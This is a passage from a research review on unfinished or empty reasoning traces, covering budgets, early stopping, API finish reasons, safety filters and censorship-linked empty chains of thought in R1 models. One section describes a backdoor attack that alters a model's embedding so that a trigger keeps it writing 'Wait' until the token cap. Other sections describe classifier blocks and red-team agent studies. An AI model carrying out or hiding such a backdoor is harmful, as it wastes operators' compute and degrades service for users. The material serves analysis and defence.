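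In competition mathematics, where cut-offs were most common, 124 of 279 traces were still open at 32,000 tokens. If each step had the same chance of closing the trace (constant *p*), about 37 of those would still have been open at 80,000. Only 21 were, even counting all the groups together. The chance of closing therefore seems to have risen late in these traces, which is the opposite of what happens in a loop. Most of the 9B model's cut-offs were slow traces.

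Two likely reasons for the difference between the studies are size and the lack of pictures in Lorup's problems. Lorup also used the presence penalty recommended for Qwen3.5, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared in the output. Tan and colleagues don't mention such a penalty when describing their settings, and leaving it out could make repetition more common.

The 9B model still gained few correct answers from a higher limit. In the hard set of 1,276 problems, 213 traces had reached the first limit, and Lorup had already forced an answer from each. Letting these traces continue produced a net gain of 32 correct answers.

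### What keeps the reasoning going

Tan and colleagues have the clearest evidence on what prevents a trace from finishing. They used 788 problems from MathVerse, a benchmark that presents the same mathematics in several forms, from text alone to a picture that contains everything. These are the shares of unfinished traces:

| Model | Text only | Mostly text | Mostly picture | Picture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
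| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 26.9% | 26.8% | 30.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3.9% | 7.2% | 13.1% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.6% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

For the 2B model, moving the information from text into the picture more than tripled the share of unfinished traces, although the mathematics stayed the same. In the stalled traces, the researchers found that the model repeatedly rechecked details such as crowded labels or a faint right-angle mark. Rereading the picture added no new information, so the uncertainty that prevented an answer remained and *p* in the calculation above stayed low.

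This can't be the whole cause, since the smallest model left unfinished more than a quarter of the problems that had no picture.

Larger Qwen models finish much more reliably than the smallest ones in the same families, which leads Kojic and colleagues to suspect that the smallest had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs. This is plausible, since a model that only imitates finished traces gets no practice in recovering from its own dead ends. But larger models are also better at solving the problems, which could be enough to explain why they finish.

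Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically penalise endless reasoning. When Kojic and colleagues trained their own model, they lowered the reward for outputs that came close to the maximum length but excluded outputs that exceeded it from the loss, so the model learned nothing directly from the ones that ran over.

Lorup's main experiment gives the guess some indirect support. Qwen3.5-9B wrote four solutions to each training problem, and Lorup fine-tuned it on the two shortest that were correct and had finished naturally, along with a small share of answers that the model had combined from its earlier attempts. After two rounds, the number of traces that reached 32,000 tokens fell from 544 to 151, and those still unfinished at 80,000 fell from 21 to 2. Overall accuracy at the 32,000-token limit barely changed, from 82.2% to 82.0%.

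Training on a model's own finished work can evidently make cut-offs much rarer. This training was not reinforcement learning, though, and the selection favoured short traces as well as finished ones. With 80,000 tokens available, however, the retrained model solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original. The same method cut the output of Olmo-3-7B, which already wrote shorter traces, by only 1% to 4%.

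### An answer long before the end

A model often reaches its final answer well before it stops reasoning. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) examined five reasoning models and found that 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer.

Lorup measured this in more detail by ending the thinking in a copy of the trace after every 2,048 tokens and making the model state an answer. The answer counts as fixed from the first point after which every stated answer matches the final one. For Qwen3.5-9B, 54% of the thinking on the hard problems came after that point, as did 64% on a broader set. In half of all traces, the answer was fixed within the first 36% of the thinking.

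Some cut-off traces also contain a settled answer that the model keeps checking, but as a group they were the least settled. On the hard problems, 36% of the thinking in traces that reached the limit came after the answer was fixed, compared with 65% in correct, finished traces. Needless checking is therefore a better explanation for wasted tokens than for missing answers.

An answer that has stopped changing isn't necessarily right. In finished traces that ended with a wrong answer, 59% of the thinking came after the answer last changed.

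The model also seldom states that it has settled on an answer. Lorup searched the traces for explicit statements of an answer that the model never later changed. Only 5% to 11% of the thinking came after the first such statement. For most of the time after the answer was fixed, it could be found only by forcing the model to answer.

### Could the model have stopped by itself?

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that reasoning models contain a usable signal for when to stop, but that the usual way of choosing tokens hides it.

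In over half of the correct solutions that three models gave to MATH-500 problems, the model continued after a step that already contained the answer. In one example, it reached the answer in 500 tokens and then wrote another 452.

They then replaced ordinary sampling with a search. The search develops several candidate traces side by side and keeps those with the highest average log-probability:

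Φ = (1/*k*) Σ ln *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *x* is the question and *k* is the number of tokens so far. A trace scores well if the model assigned high probability to its text overall, even if a single token was improbable. The search ends when the end-of-thinking marker is among the likely next tokens of a surviving candidate.

On 100 problems, a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model got 92% right with this search and used an average of 2,213 thinking tokens. With random sampling, it got 84% right and used an average of 3,126. When Huang and colleagues ranked candidates by the probability of the latest token alone, traces were even shorter, but accuracy fell to 79%. In the traces that the search selected, the marker usually ranked first among the candidates as soon as it appeared. The researchers interpret this as confidence about stopping.

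The results show that short, correct traces exist and that the model rates them highly. They are weaker evidence that an ordinary trace could have stopped earlier. The search changes the whole trace, not just its end, so some of the gain may come from picking better reasoning. It is also unclear whether the idea extends to traces that never finish, since a model that can't read a diagram may have no short, confident trace to find.

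### Keeping a trace open on purpose

An attacker might want to prolong a model's reasoning because long outputs tie up expensive hardware and slow the service for other users. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an extreme form of this attack. It makes the model likely to write words such as "Wait" or "But" whenever it completes a step, so that it keeps reopening the question.

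Zhang and colleagues tested four models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, two of them distilled from R1, on three sets of mathematics questions with a cap of 4,000 tokens. Every attacked run reached the cap, compared with 0% to 14% of runs without the attack, depending on the model and the questions. This cap is low for a reasoning model, but the questions normally took an average of only 525 to 1,631 tokens. They also report a near-perfect success rate for the attack at 20,000 tokens.

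The test sets had only 43 to 50 questions each. Their small size matters little for a success rate of 100%, but it weakens the claim that the altered models work normally when nobody triggers the attack. One model's accuracy on untriggered questions fell from 86% to 76%, or five questions out of 50. The drop is probably chance, since the alteration affects only inputs that contain the trigger, but it shows how imprecise these accuracy figures are.

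Zhang and colleagues first found a numerical input that deadlocked the model, but it did not correspond to any real word or symbol. The effect disappeared when they replaced the input with the closest real tokens, and several attempts to preserve it also failed, so they had to alter the model itself. An attacker would need to publish a tampered model and wait for a company to deploy it. The study therefore doesn't show that an ordinary user can deadlock an unaltered model with a prompt.

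Two prompts that ask for concise reasoning and one method that skips the reasoning phase did not help, and the success rate stayed at 100% with each. The result for the skipping method is consistent with the loops that Tan and colleagues saw with thinking switched off, since in both cases the model kept generating text without an open reasoning trace.

The attack shows that a strong enough tendency to write words of doubt can by itself prevent a model from finishing. It doesn't show that ordinary endless traces start this way. A model may write "Wait" because something in the problem remains unresolved, as with the ambiguous diagrams.

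Attacks through ordinary text have had milder effects. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work in which Kumar and others planted decoy problems in public material that a model might read. The decoys made the reasoning longer, but not endless. A puzzle with contradictory conditions might do more, because no answer could pass the model's own checks, but none of the experiments described here tested one.

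### What a reasoning budget recovers

A reasoning budget guarantees that the trace ends, but not that the model has reached an answer by then. Tan and colleagues tested a budget that closes the trace and forces an answer. On MathVision, it raised accuracy from 14.0% to 22.4% for the 0.8B model, from 40.1% to 46.3% for the 2B, and from 68.3% to 70.4% for the 4B.

These gains equal 16% to 20% of the traces that had failed to finish. Fewer than a quarter of such traces reached a right answer when allowed to run to 80,000 tokens. The comparison is rough, but forcing an answer seems to give much of the benefit of a far longer limit with much less computation.

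The remaining answers are mostly guesses based on unfinished reasoning. Operators also have to leave room for the answer, since a model may keep reasoning after being forced to stop.

### Stopping before the limit

Lorup calculates in hindsight that Qwen3.5-9B would have given the same answers with only 35% to 44% of its tokens if each trace had exited early, when its answer became fixed.

A rule that can use only the trace so far does much worse. When Lorup stopped each trace as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points on the hard problems and by 2.4 on the broader set. Stopping after two matching answers lowered accuracy by 13.7 and 4.5 points, respectively. Models often keep the same answer for a while and then correct it.

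Min and colleagues tried to solve this by checking whether the reasoning is still making progress. In their method, PUMA, a small separate model compares each step with the one before it. If a step mostly repeats the previous one, PUMA prompts the reasoning model for a trial answer. It stops the trace only if the reasoning model is highly confident in that answer and gives it again at the next repetitive step. The table compares PUMA with two rules based only on trial answers, averaged over five benchmarks. Each cell shows accuracy, then the share of tokens saved.

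| Model | Full trace | Stop when answers agree | DEER (stop when confident) | PUMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 58.0% | 35.1% / 81.9% | 57.9% / 21.5% | 60.2% / 35.6% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.3% | 21.9% / 83.7% | 61.2% / −30.7% | 64.7% / 20.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.7% | 23.2% / 90.9% | 81.3% / 22.4% | 82.5% / 28.2% |

DEER's negative figure means it used more tokens than the full trace, because the model has to write every trial answer. On one set of science questions, it used about four times as many.

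PUMA does best here, but it was mainly designed for traces that reach an answer. For those that don't, its fallback ends the trace after a long run of repetitive steps if at least one trial answer had reasonably high confidence. Otherwise, the model keeps reasoning.

Tan and colleagues had the same difficulty to a much greater degree. They trained three detectors to recognise when a model is ready to answer, but such detectors are little use if the model never reaches that point. On the 0.8B model, each detector stopped at most one of 3,040 traces early.

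### Giving up on the trace

Tan and colleagues therefore discard a failing trace instead of trying to get an answer out of it. Their method works as follows:

1. The model gives up to four direct answers without thinking. A small classifier estimates how likely each one is to be right, and these estimates serve as votes.
2. If one answer collects enough votes, the process ends there.
3. Otherwise the model starts a single reasoning trace. After every 1,024 tokens, a second classifier reads the model's internal state and estimates the chance that the trace will finish with the right answer.
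4. If the estimate falls below 11.8%, the system abandons the trace, and the model gives up to four more direct answers.
5. If the trace does finish, its answer counts as one vote alongside the others.

Accuracy on MathVision rose to 30.7%, 57.3% and 73.7% for the three sizes of Qwen3.5, well above the accuracy with a forced answer. In this form, the method used 1.6 to 2.4 times as many tokens as ordinary thinking. When limited to the same number of tokens as ordinary thinking, it still reached 29.3%, 53.0% and 71.2%.

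Some of the abandoned traces would have succeeded. When the researchers let these traces continue for comparison, 10.2% of the 2B model's abandoned traces reached the right answer, 30.0% finished with a wrong answer, and 59.8% never finished.

Most of the improvement came from voting among direct answers. When Tan and colleagues removed the reasoning trace from the method, the 2B model still scored 55.4%, compared with 40.1% with ordinary thinking. This didn't hold for every model. InternVL3.5-4B scored 50.1% with the full method, 49.9% with ordinary thinking, and only 38.7% with the full method minus the trace.

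Whether to fall back on direct answers depends on how well the model answers directly. The operator also needs access to the model's internal state and a set of problems with known answers to train the classifiers. A company that runs an open model can arrange both, but a customer using a closed model through an API usually cannot access its internal state.

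## Failures made outside the model

According to the system explanation, many blank or broken outputs come from the software around the model, while the model works normally. A token limit can cut off a model that is making normal progress, and a filter can stop an answer partway through.

The best evidence comes from changing only the software and checking whether the model's answers return. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K under several token limits, with the same weights, prompts and scoring. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Providers also document filters that stop an output or prevent it from starting.

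### An allowance spent on hidden reasoning

OpenAI hides the reasoning trace from developers, but its tokens still count towards the output limit. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a trace can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. If the trace uses up the limit, the developer pays for the reasoning and may get no visible text. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined when starting out with these models.

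Ganwumeng, in *API responsed with no "content" key*, posted an example from a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, nearly 60% of requests returned no answer, although the prompt never changed. One blank response used 260 tokens for the prompt, none for the answer, and 2,257 in total. The record doesn't show what the other 1,997 tokens were for, but they almost exactly fill the limit and the finish reason was "length", so the model almost certainly used them for hidden reasoning. Traces vary in length between runs, which would explain why some requests succeeded.

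Developers can run into a limit that they never set. *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API* describes stalled responses that always contained exactly 2,048 output tokens, which turned out to be a default limit. *Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down* reports occasional blank responses from an open OpenAI model hosted by the company Groq. Lowering the reasoning effort and raising the limit helped, but the developer only suspects, and has not confirmed, that the model ran out of tokens.

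Default token limits can be much higher. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* lists defaults of about 64,000 tokens in thinking mode, or 128,000 at the highest effort, compared with 8,000 when thinking is off. A developer who keeps the default should rarely see a blank answer for this reason, but one who copies a limit from an application that doesn't use thinking mode might see many.

Gemini 4 also limits the output of each request. A model may write up to 1,048,576 tokens, but a single request stops after 65,536 tokens with streaming or 32,768 without it, according to Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API*. The developer can then ask the model to continue. Google's software library does this automatically, but a program that calls the service directly could treat the pause as the end of the output.

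### What the provider reports

The finish reason, which some providers call a stop reason, is the easiest clue to what happened. The table shows the values that four providers use, with a dash for cases the comparison leaves out.

| Provider | Token limit | Refusal in the model's own words | Filter | Failed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Status `incomplete`, reason `max_output_tokens` | – | – | – |
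| Anthropic | `max_tokens`, or `model_context_window_exceeded` when the context window is full | Ordinary text | `refusal`, usually with a policy category | HTTP error code instead of a stop reason |
| Google | `MAX_TOKENS`, or `CONTINUATION` at Gemini 4's limit for one request | Ordinary text, presumably with `STOP` | `SAFETY`, `BLOCKLIST`, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` and others | – |
| DeepSeek | `length` | Ordinary text, presumably with `stop` | – | – |

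Anthropic uses different values to report that a response reached the limit set by the developer and that it filled the context window, the total space for input and output. OpenAI and DeepSeek use one value for both. The distinction matters because raising the limit can't help when the window is full.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* reserves the `refusal` value for responses stopped by a classifier, a separate program that checks content. When Claude itself declines in words, the output is ordinary text, so a count of `refusal` values misses every refusal in the sense used so far.

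Sometimes the serving system erases an answer that the model wrote. If a developer asks DeepSeek for JSON and the model writes something else, the API replaces the invalid text with spaces. The answer then looks empty, although the finish reason can still be `stop`.

Claude can also return an empty response of two or three tokens with the stop reason for a normal ending. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* attributes this to how an application builds the conversation, for example by adding text immediately after a tool call's result or by sending back Claude's finished response with nothing new. The model ends its own output in these cases, but the application's input leads it to do so. This resembles R1's empty answers to its own old traces, though the R1 experiments put the old text in the user's message.

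Stop reasons can also be missing. *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens* reports tests in which the stop reason was always null when GPT-5 reached its output token limit, but was filled in correctly for GPT-5-mini. In *Gemini 2.5 API bug*, JensRoland found that Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no finish reason when it reached its limit while thinking. A later reply in the thread says the problem appears to be fixed.

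### A score of zero for an unfinished answer

Benchmarks score blank outputs as wrong answers. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a guide to training models with reinforcement learning, describes how this happens. An evaluator copies a token limit from a test of models that don't reason, and the reasoning model reaches the limit before it gives an answer. The scoring program then records a zero, even though the model might have solved the problem with a higher limit.

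These are Verma's results for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, apparently with thinking off:

| Token limit | Outputs cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

A cut-off answer can still be right. With a limit of 256 tokens, 40.8% of outputs finished but 51.55% were right, so at least 10.75% of all outputs were right despite being cut off. In those cases, the model had presumably already given its answer and was still writing when it reached the limit.

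With thinking on and the same 256-token limit, every output was cut off. On average, reasoning used all 256 tokens and left none for an answer. Accuracy was 8.4%, perhaps because the scoring program sometimes found the right number in the unfinished reasoning.

Suppose a model attempts 100 questions. The limit cuts off 30 outputs before they reach an answer, and 63 of the other 70 are right. An evaluator who counts the cut-off outputs as wrong reports 63% accuracy, while one who drops them reports 63 ÷ 70, or 90%.

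The 63% is a fair estimate of how often a user with the same limit would get a right answer, but it doesn't measure the model's ability because it counts 30 unfinished attempts as failures to solve the problem. The 90% measures that ability only if the model would have done equally well on those 30, which is unlikely because long traces tend to come from hard questions.

With a high enough limit, the model could score anywhere from 63% to 93%. If it solved a quarter of the 30, a slightly larger share than Tan and colleagues' small models solved with a longer limit, it would score 70.5%. A stronger model might solve 20 of the 30 and score 83%. Only a rerun with a higher limit can show which estimate is closer, and its result would apply only to that limit.

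The gap between the two scores follows a simple formula:

accuracy of finished outputs − overall accuracy = *r* × *d*

Here *r* is the share of outputs that were cut off, and *d* is how much less accurate they were than the finished ones. In the example, 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, the difference between 90% and 63%. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses the size of this product to check whether truncation could have distorted its results. Only one combination of model and test exceeded the paper's threshold, with a value of 0.10. The product measures how much truncation matters, but finding the cause requires looking at the outputs. In this case, adversarial prompts had sent Qwen3-30B-A3B into loops of accent marks, so the paper attributes the truncation to the model, not the limit.

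*GVS5H* (2026) shows how much leaving out blank answers can inflate a model's score. Qwen3.8-27B scored 66.8% on a set of coding problems, or 71.8% counting only the runs that contained code. Raising the limit to 250,000 tokens increased its overall score to 70.0%, still below 71.8%. The 70.0% isn't final either, because 124 of 500 runs still reached the higher limit. At least 103 of those contained some code, so runs that reached the limit often weren't blank.

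Truncation matters most when models are compared, because it affects some far more than others. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on requests from scientists, 16.1% of runs were truncated. Two models were cut off in more than half of their runs, and two were never cut off. *K-Bench* argues against dropping truncated runs because that would raise the scores of the weakest systems.

Its data also suggest that, although the system sets the limit, the model's behaviour largely determines whether a run reaches it. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 had context windows of the same size, but Gemini was never cut off, while Muse Spark was cut off in 52.8% of runs. Muse Spark used up its window faster, partly through repeated and failing tool calls.

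Excluding truncated outputs can still make sense when a test measures something other than truncation. *LatentMD* (2026) studies formatting errors, and a text cut off at the limit is weak evidence of whether the model would have closed its formatting correctly. The paper excluded about 12% to 13% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's outputs and none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the excluded outputs were repetition loops, so the remaining ones make Gemini look more reliable than it was.

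### Filters that stop the stream

A filter that reads the request or the output can stop a response regardless of what the model would have written. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that safety classifiers on recent Claude models can decline a request before any output, which leaves an empty answer and a response that lists zero output tokens. They can also cut the text off partway, in which case Anthropic tells developers to discard it. The API marks the request as successful in both cases, so a developer who monitors only errors won't notice.

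The classifiers cover cyberattacks, biological harm, work on competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general category of other prohibited uses. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can trigger several of these categories. When a response is blocked before any output, Anthropic charges for it only in categories where it measures few false positives. It does not charge for such blocks in the cyberattack and general categories, presumably because the classifiers make more mistakes there.

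The rule on extracting reasoning is a problem for anyone studying chains of thought. A prompt that asks Claude to write out its private reasoning, in the answer or in a JSON field, can trigger the classifier and lead to an empty response, even if the question itself is harmless.

Developers can also have another model answer a blocked request. Later requests in the same conversation may then go straight to that model for about an hour. A researcher who uses this option needs to check the model name in each response, because the answer may not come from the model under test.

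Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* includes separate values for possible safety violations, possible copyright violations and forbidden terms. A particular name or phrase can therefore halt a chatbot, even if the model was writing an ordinary sentence. When a filter blocks streamed output for safety, the content is empty. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* describes a separate field for filter results on the user's prompt.

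These documents show that filters can cause both blank and broken answers. They don't give rates, so it is unclear how many of the blanks users report come from filters.

### An agent that broke off on the news

The cause is harder to establish when the provider reports only an error. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to make AI agents fail. One agent, Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model developed and hosted by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Quinn could search the web and replied through the chat service Discord.

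Its output broke off on two politically sensitive subjects, each time with the message "An unknown error occurred":

- A researcher asked about a study of topics that language models avoid, which had used prefilling to test DeepSeek-R1 on the Tiananmen Square protests. Quinn began a summary that stopped mid-sentence, right after an end-of-thinking marker.
- When the researcher asked for help with the error, Quinn started a longer summary. It broke off while naming R1's opening marker, and a sentence in Chinese followed, saying that it could not answer for the time being and suggesting another topic.
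- The researcher also asked about the 20-year prison sentence of the Hong Kong media owner Jimmy Lai. This time the output stopped mid-phrase while Quinn was still reasoning. It had listed the main facts and begun to note what the sentence meant.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that Moonshot's API interfered with the replies, which is plausible. In the two replies about R1, the visible reasoning was complete and the answer had begun, while the output about Lai never reached an answer. All three broke off mid-sentence, so Quinn had not finished writing. The Chinese sentence also reads like a standard refusal, but either the model or a filter could have produced it.

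The two replies about R1 may have another explanation. Quinn was writing about thinking markers and reproduced them in its answer, where a parser could have misread them. Both replies broke off at a marker. But this can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier marker in the first reply caused no problem and the output about Lai contained no markers.

The case study doesn't establish the cause. It reports no test of the same model on another host and no comparison with similar questions about uncontroversial news. The question about Lai also went to Ash, a second agent running on Kimi K2.5, but the case study prints only Quinn's output. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, also had bugs during the study, though Shapira and colleagues describe them in scheduled tasks, not in ordinary replies. Censorship trained into the weights could also be the cause, but it would more likely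 produce a refusal or an evasive answer than an error.

### Telling the model from the system

Four tests can narrow down the cause of a blank or broken output:

| Test | Result that points to the system | Result that points to the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the stop reason and token counts | A filter value or an error | A normal ending after very few tokens | The reason can be missing or too general |
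| Raise the token limit | The answer appears | The trace fills the new limit as well | A slow trace can look endless |
| Read the raw token stream | It contains an answer that the user never received | It ends with an end-of-sequence token inside the trace | Many services hide it |
| Run the same weights on another host | The answer appears | The output breaks off in the same way | Hosts differ in more than their filters |

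The stop reason is easy to save, but researchers often don't save it. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) could not measure truncation in its original data because the records had no stop reasons or token counts. Its software had also shortened each saved answer to a few hundred characters, so even a complete answer could look cut off. A later rerun stored full responses and stop reasons.

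Some failures leave too little evidence to identify their cause. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, a failed request to Gemini Pro left no answer and no token count, and the error record could not show whether the connection had failed or the software had been unable to read the response. The study also had 17 outputs from Qwen models that contained a trace but no answer, but their immediate cause is clear because all had reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

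Raising the limit works only if the provider allows it. According to the same study, when truncation is frequent and seems to come from a provider's own limit, the evaluators at MathArena, a mathematics benchmark, consider running the model again with another provider.

A raw token stream is the most direct evidence, and some hosts reveal more of it than others. On Google Cloud, DeepSeek-V3.1 returns its reasoning and answer together in the answer field, with the end-of-thinking marker between them. This lets a researcher see whether the model closed its trace, though it would be a nuisance in a chat application.

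With open weights, a researcher can also calculate how likely a model was to stop at each point. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) did something similar after its evaluation had failed to store stop reasons. It used an 8-billion-parameter model to calculate these probabilities for the outputs of the models under test. In the outputs that seemed cut off, the probability of the end-of-turn token never exceeded 0.1%. This is evidence that those outputs had not ended naturally, though the probabilities came from a different model than the ones that wrote the text.

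Comparing hosts requires more than one prompt, because a single answer that appears on one host and not on another is weak evidence about filters. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which the same distilled reasoning model ran on five serving programs with the same prompts, precision and hardware. Its accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.60 percentage points, partly because of default settings and partly because of small numerical differences. Hosts may also recognise different end-of-thinking markers, as R1's did.

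Kimi K2.5's weights are public, so researchers could still run these tests on a case like Quinn's. They would give the model the same questions and search results many times on both Moonshot's service and another host, then do the same with uncontroversial news stories of equal length. If only the sensitive answers broke off, and only on Moonshot's service, a filter would be the most likely cause. If they broke off on both hosts, the cause would more likely be the model or the agent software.

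## Is an empty chain of thought a refusal?

Quinn's replies broke off on politically sensitive news, possibly because of a filter at the provider. DeepSeek's R1 models, by contrast, often close the reasoning trace immediately on such subjects and give an apology or a stock political statement, even when researchers run the weights themselves without a provider. This behaviour is called thought suppression.

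DeepSeek's *Update README.md*, which advises forcing the opening marker, doesn't identify the queries on which R1 skips thinking. It treats the skipping as a quality problem and doesn't mention safety or politics.

An empty trace contains no words, so it can't be a refusal in the sense used so far. But it could be closely tied to one, in at least three ways:

- **One decision.** The model settles on declining before it reasons, and the empty trace and the apology both follow from that.
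- **Stock responses.** Training has taught the model to give ready-made responses without reasoning on some subjects, and only some of these responses are refusals.
- **A push towards refusal.** The empty trace itself makes the model more likely to decline than it would have been after reasoning.

On political questions, most refusals come with an empty trace, but a large share of empty traces are followed by something other than a refusal. This suggests that empty traces and refusals are not the same decision, since they would otherwise nearly always occur together.

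### Empty traces on political questions

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, tested three distilled R1 models on 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, 513 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. The politically sensitive prompts came from two public collections and were chosen because Chinese models were likely to censor them. A program checked whether each trace was empty and searched the answer for common refusal phrases.

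| Model | Prompts | Empty trace | Refusal phrase | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Sensitive | 59.8% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| 1.5 billion | Harmful | 2.0% | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| 1.5 billion | Harmless | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 7 billion | Sensitive | 75.3% | 32.4% | 31.5% |
| 7 billion | Harmful | 5.1% | 23.0% | 4.3% |
| 7 billion | Harmless | 2.4% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 32 billion | Sensitive | 74.8% | 43.6% | 41.6% |
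| 32 billion | Harmful | 2.9% | 25.7% | 2.5% |
| 32 billion | Harmless | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

The models left the trace empty on 60% to 75% of the sensitive prompts and on at most about 5% of the others. On the sensitive prompts, at least 95% of each model's refusals had an empty trace. When the 7-billion-parameter model reasoned about a sensitive prompt, it refused 4% of the time, compared with 42% when the trace was empty.

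That is good evidence of a link, but it isn't an identity. Depending on the model, 44% to 58% of the empty traces on sensitive prompts led to an answer with no refusal phrase. As a share of all outputs on sensitive prompts, these cases made up 33% to 44%. (The paper's text gives "more than 44%", slightly above the highest figure that follows from its own table.)

These shares are approximate because the program only matched phrases. Its list included general wording such as "there is no", which can occur in a political statement. The program could also miss a refusal that used unusual wording.

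These models reasoned before 81% to 90% of their refusals of harmful requests, which suggests that closing the trace is not simply how they refuse. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter model received a request for a graphic torture scene. Its trace included possible reasons for the request, a reminder that guidelines could forbid such a description, and a decision to refuse politely. Cyberey and Evans suspect that DeepSeek trained R1 in a similar way to OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall safety rules while it reasons.

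The few empty traces on harmful requests usually led to refusals, in 22 of 26 cases for the 7-billion-parameter model. In one exception, when asked how to use brainwashing to change someone's beliefs, that model skipped the trace and produced a statement about China's core socialist values.

### Statements in place of refusals

Many of the answers without a refusal phrase are statements of this kind. When asked about the geopolitical consequences of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the 32-billion-parameter model left the trace empty and wrote that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. The model didn't decline to answer, but it didn't address the question either.

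The full R1 model responds to censored prompts with standard positive statements about China far more often than with refusals. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, taken from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed any prompt that at least one of three other models treated as harmful, so that the rest would reflect DeepSeek's own restrictions. R1 left the trace empty in all the remaining cases, giving a positive statement in 97.3% of them and refusing in 2.7%.

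These figures don't show how often R1 censors political questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that it had censored. They also defined both kinds of censorship as having no reasoning, so the absence of traces is partly a result of how they selected the sample. The split between statements and refusals is more informative.

It differs greatly from the results of Cyberey and Evans, who found refusal phrases after 42% to 56% of the empty traces on sensitive prompts. The choice of prompts probably explains part of the gap. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini censored about 83% of the prompts in an existing public collection, which appears to be the main one Cyberey and Evans used. Many of those prompts are requests for help that a model might decline for reasons unrelated to politics. After Naseh and colleagues filtered out such requests, few explicit refusals remained.

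Whether a refusal accompanies an empty trace also depends on the subject. Cyberey and Evans found that 90% of prompts on the Tiananmen Square protests led to an empty trace and a refusal phrase, while 95% of those on Taiwan's sovereignty led to an empty trace with no refusal. A plausible reason is that the Chinese government has a fixed position on Taiwan that a model can repeat, but prefers silence about Tiananmen. If so, the model gives the stock response it has learned for each subject rather than choosing between answering and declining.

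### A correlation of 0.96 and 0.60

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found a similar imbalance in a larger R1-derived model with 70 billion parameters. They built an automated search for subjects that a model refuses to discuss, then took a balanced set of 300 refusals and non-refusals from its results.

They report two figures. Recall, the share of refusals that had an empty trace, was 0.96. Precision, the share of empty traces that led to a refusal, was 0.60. If "balanced" means 150 refusals and 150 other responses, the counts must have been roughly these:

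| | Refused | Did not refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty trace | 144 | 96 | 240 |
| Reasoning present | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 300 |

An empty trace was a weak sign of refusal, since 64% of the responses that weren't refusals had one too. Its precision was 0.60, only modestly better than guessing, because half of all the responses were refusals. The presence of reasoning was a better sign that a response was not a refusal, which was true of 54 of the 60 responses with a trace (90%).

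These responses came from a search for forbidden subjects, so they probably include many more empty traces than responses to everyday questions would. Cyberey and Evans saw empty traces on only 1.6% to 3% of harmless prompts.

Rager and colleagues read the responses that had an empty trace but no refusal and found two kinds. Some were long answers that matched the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and others were answers of three sentences or fewer to harmless questions. The harmless questions apparently gave the model nothing to censor, and it may have skipped its reasoning because they were easy.

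### Does emptying the trace cause refusals?

Rager and colleagues tested whether an empty trace makes a refusal more likely, which a correlation can't show. They took 100 harmless questions that the model normally answered, forced the trace to be empty, and had the model write its answer. It refused three, including a question about the types of tea and where they come from.

With 100 questions, the true rate could be as high as about 8%, but an empty trace is clearly not enough to make the model refuse. The test is weaker evidence about sensitive questions. The model has no reason to decline a question about tea, so an empty trace could push it towards refusal without changing the answer. A stronger test would use borderline questions that the model normally reasons about and sometimes refuses.

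Rager and colleagues also looked for a push too weak to change the answer. They compared two words that the model could write immediately after the trace: "Sorry", which often begins a refusal, and "Okay", which served as a reference. For each word, the model computes a logit, the raw score that it then converts into a probability. The difference between the two logits is

*D* = logit(Sorry) − logit(Okay) = ln [*p*(Sorry) ÷ *p*(Okay)]

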